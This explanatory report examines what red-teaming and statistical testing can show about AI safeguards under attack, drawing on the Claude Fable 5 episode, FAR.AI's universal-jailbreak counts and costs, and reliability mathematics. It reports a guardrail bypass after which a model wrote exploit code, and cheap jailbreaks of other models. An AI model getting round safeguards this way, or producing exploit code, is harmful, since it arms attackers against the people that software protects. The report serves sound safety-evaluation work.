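# What extensive testing can and cannot show about systems under attack

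## What a testing campaign is asked to show

Adversarial testing means attacking a system to learn how it fails. Software engineers do it by hand and with programs that feed millions of unusual inputs to a target. Developers of AI models use a version called red-teaming, in which people and other models try to get a system to give help it should withhold, such as working code for a cyberattack. Testers find failures in each round, the developer fixes them, and testers usually find fewer in the next. Eventually they find almost none, and someone has to decide whether to release the system.

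Developers then tend to argue that the system is safe to deploy because they tested it a lot and the latest tests found little or nothing new. Other things equal, a system that has survived a million attacks is more likely to be safe than one that nobody has attacked. But the premises concern past tests by particular testers, while the conclusion concerns future use by people the developer has never met, some of them hostile. The argument also needs a reason to expect the test results to hold for those people, and a large number of tests is not enough to supply it.

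This argument arose in public over Claude Fable 5, an AI model with filters against misuse in cybersecurity and other fields. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, and a US government directive forced the company to withdraw it on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that government bodies, private organisations and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, researchers at Amazon, outside that campaign, had found a way around the guardrails, after which the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic called this an edge case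 and said that weaker models could find the same flaws. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted its restrictions on June 30 and the model returned to users on July 1.

The bypass Amazon found was narrow, so it did not refute Anthropic's test result that nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic said in its statement that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any current model. According to Anthropic, the government acted because a bypass existed at all. More hours of the same testing would not have settled that disagreement, because Anthropic and the government wanted the testing to show different things.

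### What Dijkstra ruled out, and what he left open

The standard warning about testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". Dijkstra drew this conclusion from a piece of arithmetic, which people usually leave out when they quote the line.

Dijkstra's university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2 to the power of 54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore sample only a negligible fraction of them, and may miss entire classes of multiplication that are in some way critical. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of showing that the circuit was correct was to reason from its structure.

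So the remark is about black boxes with very many inputs. It leaves several weaker claims standing. One is exhaustion: where the set of inputs is small enough, a tester can run every one of them, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The same essay notes that tests establish correct behaviour at least on the inputs tested. (For a language model even this needs care. Such models usually draw their answers partly at random, so a prompt that a model refused on Monday may get through on Tuesday.)

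Testing can also rule out the crudest disasters. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have exposed it. The first Space Shuttle software had a start-up bug that appeared with a probability above one in a hundred, and a modest number of realistic tests would probably have caught it.

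The most useful of the surviving claims is about how rarely a program fails. Bertolino and Strigini separate the probability that a program contains no faults from the probability that it fails on a given demand. A demand is one occasion on which the program has to do its job. Dijkstra's argument is a very strong objection to using tests to establish the first probability, but a much weaker one to using them to put an upper limit on the second. Engineers of critical systems mostly ask for a limit of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as one in a million demands. Engineers can use statistics to work out how many failure-free tests would justify a given bound, but only after someone has specified what counts as a failure and where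 the demands come from.

### Failures, ordinary users and attackers

In this report, a failure is a run in which the system does something the stated safety claim rules out. This is narrower than general engineering usage, where a failure is any departure from specified or expected behaviour and a fault is the underlying cause. An assistant that gets a date wrong has failed in the general sense, but the error doesn't count against a claim about weapons. Bertolino and Strigini treat safety in the same way, as reliability with respect to dangerous failures only. Under this definition, the Amazon finding is a failure if Anthropic's claim is "no help with exploiting software", but not if the claim is "no universal jailbreak".

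When users mean no harm, their requests follow an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. The profile determines how often inputs that trigger faults occur, so a tester who draws test cases from it at random can estimate how often users will encounter failures.

Even in this friendly case, Bloomfield and Rushby require that the test set-up reproduce the real environment, that the profile be accurate and the sampling faithful to it, that the check for success or failure be correct, and that there be enough tests. The future must also resemble the past. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. One may then conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating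 domain. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the profile has changed and the conclusion may no longer hold.

An attacker does not draw requests from the profile. Suppose that one request in a billion slips past a filter. A service with a million requests a day from ordinary users would receive such a request about once in three years. An attacker who has found one can send it repeatedly and post it on a forum. Its rarity protects the system only while nobody is looking for it. Dijkstra wanted his multiplier to get every product right because no one could know in advance which few products the machine would have to compute. An attacker makes the position worse by deliberately choosing cases that the system gets wrong.

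A test against attackers needs a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, and what access, knowledge and budget they have. The most important attacker to test against is the adaptive attacker, who chooses each input based on the defence and the system's earlier responses. Even a fixed list of a million severe attacks does not represent this attacker, because its inputs do not change in response to what the system does.

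The choice of inputs can greatly affect how many failures a test finds. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users circumvented within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. But that is one anecdote, and there were many more users than evaluators. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from a nonprofit that researches AI security, offers a better comparison. It describes running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert-guided attacks included, the totals were 448 and 249. On both models, the expert-guided attacks found several times as many jailbreaks as the random ones, in half as many attempts.

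A tester can still report a failure rate against attacks, but that rate applies to the system together with a particular method of generating inputs, and it changes when the method changes.

Two further terms describe how far a campaign has got. Coverage is the share of a declared set of cases, classes or combinations that testing has reached. FAR.AI, for instance, assembled a taxonomy of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, and a tester could count how many of them, or how many pairs, a campaign has tried. Full coverage of that set wouldn't show how a system responds to an undocumented technique. Convergence is the flattening of the discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct findings against testing effort. Once the curve flattens, further effort of the same kind finds little that is new. "Few new failures" in the argument for release refers to convergence. The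 curve may flatten because few failures remain or because the testers have run out of ideas, in which case a different kind of testing might still find more.

### Three spaces to sample

Testing an AI system's defence involves sampling three separate things: the attacks people might try, the configurations in which the defence might run, and the legitimate uses it has to let through. Talking about "the" test results hides this distinction.

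A testing campaign needs to cover both attacks and legitimate uses. A filter that refuses everything will pass every attack test, so a clean attack record means little without knowing how the filter treats legitimate requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, soon after Fable 5's release, asking it "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards and moved the user to a less capable model. A very low rate of false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a defence blocks, also means little if the filter lets attacks through.

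Both measurements apply only to the defence as it was configured on the day of the test, with a particular model, filter and blocking threshold. The protein question was already getting a normal answer by the time the article on Fable 5 appeared. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless. The Decoder reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding. In August, Anthropic made a change in the other direction, retuning the biology safeguards. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology questions that fell back to a weaker model by 85 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

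Each of these changes may have been an improvement, but each also made it uncertain whether earlier measurements still apply. A filter that lets through far more biology questions may let through just as few dangerous ones as before if it has become better at telling them apart, which is how Anthropic describes the update. The old attack results can't establish that, so someone has to attack the new filter to find out.

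Configurations vary across a product line as well as over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to what each can do. If testing finds no way past Sol's safeguards, how much that shows about Luna depends on how much of the defence the two models share.

### The form of a complete claim

"Safe to deploy" is too vague for any test to support or refute. A testable claim has roughly this form: *we hold, with this much confidence, that this version of the system, with its defences configured this way, will fail in this defined way with at most this probability when attackers of this kind have up to this attempt budget over this period.* The attempt budget is the number of tries, or the amount of time or money, that an attacker is assumed to have. Leaving out any one element causes a different problem.

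| Element | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System version | People go on citing the result after the developer has replaced the filter |
| Failure | One reader counts an incident as a breach, another as an edge case |
| Attacker | A novice's lack of success passes for an expert's |
| Attempt budget | A hundred fruitless tries look as good as a million |
| Period | A tolerable rate per use adds up to near-certain failure over years |
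| Bound | Nobody can compare the risk with the harm |
| Confidence | A lucky sample looks like a strong system |

The period is the element that people most easily forget. Bertolino and Strigini show why it matters with three examples that share a failure probability of one in ten million per demand. A shutdown system in a nuclear plant might face 60 demands in thirty years, which gives it about a six in a million chance of ever failing. A flight-critical system across a fleet of 400 airliners faces some 3.6 million flights in the same period, and the chance of at least one failure is about 30 percent. For a critical part in a million cars, which make three billion trips in ten years, failure is practically certain. An AI assistant with many users is closer to the cars than to the reactor in the number of demands it faces.

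FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to a complete claim than most public results. It names the models and defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber threats. The attackers use documented techniques, combined at random or by experts. The search found a universal jailbreak for roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The cost also depends on the unit being measured, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a figure of $24 for Grok's weakest domain alone.

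The $14,200 is a lower limit for that search method, and an attacker with a better idea might pay less. The headline result also lacks a time period and a confidence level, and the safeguards it describes have since changed. FAR.AI published on July 29, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards about nine days later. FAR.AI also states that meeting the standard it published alongside the result does not make a model secure. Still, a reader can see what it would take to check or overturn the result. That is much harder with the claim in the introduction to OpenAI's system card that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The card later reports the work in detail, but that claim specifies no attacker, budget or number, and claims like it tend to be the ones people repeat.

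### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company has built an AI assistant for the general public and put a filter in front of it, meant to block one kind of dangerous help. The company claims that the assistant will not give that help, so any run in which it does is a failure. Testers make 10,000 attack attempts and record no failures. They also send 2,000 legitimate requests, and the filter refuses 30 of them. Based on these results, the company drafts a sentence for its release notes: "After extensive testing, we have found the assistant safe to deploy."

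## How many clean runs support what failure rate

The company in the example has 10,000 attack attempts and no failures. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of ending in a failure, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the harder it becomes to put a clean record down to luck. Statisticians usually tolerate luck of one in twenty, and solve

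(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", n clean runs support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) credits the formal version to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. If a system has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a benchmark Kaur discusses, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 percent at the same confidence.

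For the company, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent per attempt. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of this size would finish without a failure. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.03 percent, because calculating that probability would require an assumption about the likely rates before testing began. The 0.03 percent figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. If it is close to the limit, a million more attempts of the same kind would produce about 300 failures.

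| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The calculation also works when there are a few failures. The exact binomial bound is the failure rate p at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. One failure in the company's 10,000 attempts would raise the limit from 0.030 to 0.047 percent. The same method, applied from both sides, puts the filter's rate of false refusals (30 in 2,000, or 1.5 percent) between about 1.0 and 2.1 percent.

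*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software had to shut it down safely in an emergency. The design allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, and the utility offered to demonstrate this statistically with a simulator that produced realistic emergencies. The parties agreed on 5,000 demands without a failure, although 4,603 are enough for 99 percent confidence, because 0.999 to the power of 4,603 is about 0.01. One in 1,000 is a modest target for a reactor, and it was acceptable only because other safeguards backed up the software, including a simpler system that used no software.

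### Targets that testing cannot reach

Aircraft have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for missions of 1 to 10 hours. A system that just meets 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10^10 hours. The expected wait for the first failure is therefore 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at the same time. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

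They also examined a shortcut that resembles the argument that software is ready for release because its failure counts are falling. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates seen as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates it. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^-15. According to the fitted curve, programmers would reach that probability by removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years of testing.

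The testing time depends on how fast a system handles its inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. They set the case aside because flight control doesn't work this way. An AI filter is easier to test in this respect because a developer can run many copies at once, and may be able to afford a million clean runs, though perhaps not a billion.

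In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. They tracked a command and control system through 130 failures, each followed by a repair. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and repaired first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

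They also conclude that, for someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure. Such a person would have to observe a billion clean hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

Other evidence would have to be strong to fill the gap. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer watches a system run for a thousand hours without failure and wants to believe it has an even chance of surviving a million. The observer must have put that chance at 46 percent before the test began, so the thousand hours contributed very little. A developer's good record also helps less than one might hope. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight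 give 90 percent, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion claim needs.

Twenty years after submitting that paper, Littlewood and Strigini still held to its basic message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results could be trusted. They also explained that they had meant only that each kind of evidence can support claims up to some limit, which differs from system to system. People had often misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim was possible.

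### How a prior changes the answer

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a distribution showing how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. Experts can seldom supply a whole distribution, but conservative Bayesian inference needs much less from them. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an expert makes a single judgement, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005". The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that judgement.

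Before any testing, that prior puts 99 percent of the weight on a failure probability of exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1 percent on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. This is 21 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent weight on a system that always fails.

Now the system handles 50 demands without failure, so it cannot be one that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 2 percent of the time, which could survive 50 demands by luck. Bishop and colleagues calculate a new worst case of 0.00057.

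If the expert had been only 90 percent confident, the same formula would give about 0.0013. An assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely would get 1/52, or 0.019. The same 50 clean demands can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than 30, solely because of prior beliefs. A developer who wants to use the smallest number has to justify the 99 percent confidence behind it, which looks difficult for AI safeguards given how often people have got around earlier ones.

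However many clean runs follow, the expert in this example can never claim a failure rate below 0.0005, because the original judgement does not rule out a rate of exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a very simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it is much harder to defend for a language model.

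The worst case also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the chance of surviving a given number of future demands, including after tests with some failures. The most pessimistic prior for that chance differs from the one for a limit on the failure rate. Multiplying the 0.00057 above by the number of demands in a year still gives a safe upper limit on the chance of a failure in that year, but the limit may be higher than necessary. Finding the exact worst case takes a separate calculation.

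### Repairs, retakes and when to stop

In the reactor case, the regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so a failure would end the test and the utility would have to make a repair. Giving the repaired program the same test again, as if it were new, is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. A program with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1 percent chance of passing each time. With unlimited retakes, it would eventually pass even if the supplier repaired nothing.

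Their alternative counts all the evidence and starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. The first test needs 4,602 clean demands, one fewer than the classical calculation. If the program fails on demand 1,000, the next test needs 5,635. If it fails on the last demand, the next test needs only 2,033, because most of the earlier evidence still counts in its favour.

That last result may seem lenient, and it depends on how one states the target. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set a target for the probability of completing a given number of future demands without failure, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. If such a target also requires 4,602 clean demands at first, any failure makes the next test longer than the first. Even a failure on the last demand raises the requirement to at least 4,627.

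Both versions assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This assumption is pessimistic if the repair works and optimistic if it introduces a worse fault. The second possibility is especially important for an AI filter, because retraining can change the response to any input, including those the filter handled correctly before. If the company finds a failure on attempt 6,000 and retrains the filter, it is safest not to count the 5,999 earlier successes as evidence about the retrained filter. The company should still report the failed round.

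Even when nothing is repaired, a test can mislead if testers decide when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose they want 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They plan 4,603 runs, but if one fails they continue to 6,636, which would have been enough had they allowed for one failure from the start. If a second fails, they continue to 8,403. Each number is correct for a test whose length is fixed in advance, but the extensions give a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 extra chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent with one extension and to about 2 percent with two, and if there is no limit on extensions it will eventually pass.

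Testers can avoid this by fixing the stopping rule beforehand, or by using one that remains valid whenever they stop. In a simple version of the second kind, testers keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.9999/0.999, slightly more than 1, after each clean run and divide it by ten after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected score stays at 1, and if the rate is higher, the expected score falls. In both cases, Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often the testers look.

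Reaching 100 takes about 5,115 clean runs, plus about 2,557 more for each failure. With no failures, that is about 500 more runs than the fixed plan needs, which seems reasonable in exchange for being able to check the results during testing. The guarantee holds only if the system stays the same throughout.

### Telling two versions apart

Showing that a new version fails less often than the old one usually takes far more runs than showing that a failure rate is low. If the true failure rate is p, the share of failures in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the difference between two such shares has a standard deviation √2 times as large. To detect a true difference d, testers need that standard deviation to be several times smaller than d. It shrinks only with the square root of n, so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/d². For an 80 percent chance of detecting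 the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² runs.

Suppose the company hopes a new filter has cut false refusals from 1.5 to 1.0 percent. To detect that cut, it needs about 7,900 legitimate requests for each version, and it has sent 2,000. To detect a cut from 1.5 to 1.25 percent, it would need nearly 35,000 for each. For attacks, it would need about 48,000 attempts per version to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

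Small tests can therefore produce striking differences by chance. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set-up and 1 in 72 under the plain one. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the sixfold difference may reflect a serious problem or only chance. *PresenceBench* rightly does not claim that the set-up reduces safety.

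When harms are rare, clean results do little to distinguish one harm rate from another half as high. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts reduce the odds on a rate of 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 2,000, only to 0.77 of their previous value. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds on a rate against half that rate if the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Far fewer prompts are needed for more common harms. For example, 458 clean prompts reduce the odds on a rate of 1 in 100, against 1 in 200, by a factor of ten.

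### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These numbers all depend on the assumption that the runs are independent. This is plausible for a reactor, because emergencies are rare and the system resets between them, but attack attempts are often variations on one another. Suppose the company's 10,000 attempts consist of 200 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The company then has only 200 independent results, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

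Repeating a prompt is also useful because language models answer partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5 percent of answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers least random. The estimated failure probabilities were near zero with few samples per prompt, then rose with more samples before settling. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, which matters a great deal if an attacker can keep trying.

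*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5 percent chance that their results tend to repeat. As clean runs accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean record starts to look like a sign that the tests were too easy or that the judge was missing failures. The fall to zero comes from assuming the worst form of dependence that the assessor can't rule out, so it isn't a forecast of what happens in practice. Still, it gives testers a reason to look for such causes before adding many more runs.

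The judge, whether a person or a program, decides which runs count as failures. If it catches only a share s of the actual failures, a clean record limits s × p, so the limit on p becomes 3/(s × n). A judge that catches half the failures doubles the company's limit to 0.06 percent. Testers can measure s by giving the judge known failures, but that test has its own uncertainty. A judge that recognises 50 out of 50 may still miss almost 6 percent of failures like those. If the judge misses every failure of one kind, such as harmful answers in a language it reads badly, no number of runs will provide a limit for that kind.

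False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms in the company's 10,000 attempts. Someone has to read them, and a reviewer who expects false alarms may dismiss a real failure. In *PresenceBench*, agreement on the safety ratings was 99.72 percent, or one disagreement in 360 cases. That is nearly three times the rate that the reactor's engineers were trying to rule out.

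The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored 9,000 answers per model under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other non-refusal, and both plus gibberish. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14 percent of answers but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10 percent. A developer who chose the definition after seeing these results could make either model look better.

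The system must also stay the same throughout the runs. If a developer switches to a new filter halfway through 10,000 clean runs, only the last 5,000 apply to the filter that users will get, and they support an upper limit of 0.06 percent on the failure rate.

The last assumption is that test inputs come from the operational profile. To meet it, the reactor's testers listed types of emergency, such as a burst pipe, assigned a probability to each, and then sampled details such as the size and position of the break. Nobody has a comparable list for attacks on an AI system.

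Suppose a system always treats the same input in the same way, and let F be the set of inputs on which it fails. The 10,000 clean runs show that the testers' inputs fall in F at most 0.03 percent of the time. Users generate inputs differently, but if no input is more than M times as likely to come from users as from testers, users' inputs fall in F at most M × 0.03 percent of the time. For M = 10, that is 0.3 percent, which is still informative.

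An attacker who has found an input in F sends that input every time. If the testers' method would have produced it once in a trillion runs, M is at least a trillion and the limit on the failure probability becomes at least 300 million. Probabilities never exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out. A hundred times as many clean runs would reduce it to three million, which still rules nothing out. The company can defend its 0.03 percent for attempts generated the way its testers generated them, but it has no figure for an attacker who chooses the input.

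Kaur suggests testing with an attack procedure that usually breaks an unsafe system and rarely breaks a safe one. If the procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison above. Those percentages are illustrative. To measure the real rates, testers would need systems they already knew to be safe or unsafe against the attackers in question.

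## Measuring how much of an input space has been tested

The company's testers might object that they worked through the kinds of attack they knew, rather than attacking at random, and left few gaps. That is a claim about coverage, which is the fraction of a total that has been tested, so they would need to specify the total.

To measure coverage, testers have to divide the possible inputs into classes, publish the list and count the classes they have reached. The choice of list largely decides the result. Suppose again that the 10,000 attempts are rewordings of only 200 ideas. The company's policy forbids eight kinds of request, and the testers tried all eight, using 30 of the 60 techniques in a catalogue. They can truthfully report that they covered 100 percent of the kinds of request, 50 percent of the techniques, or practically none of the possible prompts. They could also count combinations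 of one kind of request with one technique. There are 480 of these, and 200 ideas that use one combination each cover at most 42 percent of them.

Measuring coverage by dividing an input space into classes assumes that the system handles all inputs in a class the same way. If it does, one test per class is enough, but otherwise a class can count as covered while some of its inputs still cause failures. Software engineers have studied this problem longer in code than in other systems.

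### Code coverage

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes they reach at the program's decision points. A test cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so low coverage reveals a gap. High coverage is harder to interpret because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. For example, a test with x = 3 covers a line that divides by x, but that line fails only when x is zero.

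Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random subsets from the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,089 lines. They made small changes to the programs, such as negating a condition, and counted how many of these "mutants" each subset detected. Subsets with higher statement coverage detected far more, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95, but they also contained more tests. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate, and for one program it was almost zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find untested code but is a poor target.

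Six years later, Holmes and other researchers criticized this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argued that holding the number of tests fixed creates an artificial comparison, because developers add tests to exercise more of the program rather than to reach a certain number. Random subsets also cause a statistical problem. In one case, 42 percent of the available tests detected the fault, so practically every subset did too, which left no variation for any measure to explain. Chen and colleagues instead built test sets by adding only tests that increased coverage. On average over 231 real faults, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size.

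Coverage is therefore useful for choosing the next test, but it is much weaker evidence about the faults that remain. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, in which code coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release.

The value of coverage also depends on how the tests were written. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. The correlation was weak when the models saw the buggy code instead. One buggy method treated two identical pieces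 of text as different because they were stored in different formats. A model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that covered the faulty line but would fail if the bug were fixed.

Coverage can't distinguish good test suites from bad ones when nearly all of them have full coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100 percent and had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of mutants (versions of the code with deliberate changes) that the tests detected. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) notes that two fuzzers, programs that generate unusual inputs automatically, can cover the same number of connections in a program's code while sharing hardly any of them. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found that fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs, but the one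 with the best coverage may not find the most. A report that lists which input classes were reached is more useful than one that gives only their share.

Code coverage also can't reveal a feature that the programmer forgot, because that feature has no lines to cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures coverage against the prompt that describes a programming task instead of against the program. Higher prompt coverage multiplied the odds of detecting a fault by 3 to 13, depending on the benchmark and the model that computed the coverage. The advantage disappeared in larger test sets, which already caught most faults. The equivalent for an AI safeguard would be coverage of the safety policy, but this would miss any harm the policy doesn't list.

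### Combinations of attributes

A neural network runs the same code on every input, so a handful of inputs can execute all of it. But its behaviour depends on the numerical weights set during training. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, proposes measuring the inputs directly instead. Testers describe each input by a set of attributes and count which combinations of values their tests contain.

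Suppose the company describes an attack by ten attributes, such as the kind of harm, the language, the disguise and the length of the conversation, and allows five values for each. There are 5^10, or 9,765,625, full combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes, each with 125 combinations, for a total of 15,000 triples.

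Each test has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples of values at once. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and covering every triple takes at least 125. Practical designs need more tests than this, but far fewer than the millions of full combinations. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, note that the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes if the number of values per attribute and the size of the combinations stay fixed.

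Even random tests do well on small combinations. A random test contains a particular combination of t values with probability 1/5^t, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/5^t)^n. This gives the following average coverage:

| Size of combination | Number of combinations | Covered by 100 random tests | Covered by 10,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 98% | practically 100% |
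| 3 | 15,000 | 55% | practically 100% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 15% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3% | 96% |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The same 100 tests can thus give a coverage figure of 98 percent or 0.001 percent. The relevant row depends on how many attributes must take particular values at once for the system to fail.

NIST studied 15 years of recall data for medical devices to see how many factors it takes to cause a software fault. Kuhn reports that a single factor caused 65 percent of the faults, and one or two factors caused 96 percent. Faults in browsers, servers and databases were mostly more complicated, but NIST saw no failure in any of these fields that involved more than six factors. If that held for the company's assistant, testing every six-way combination would be nearly exhaustive.

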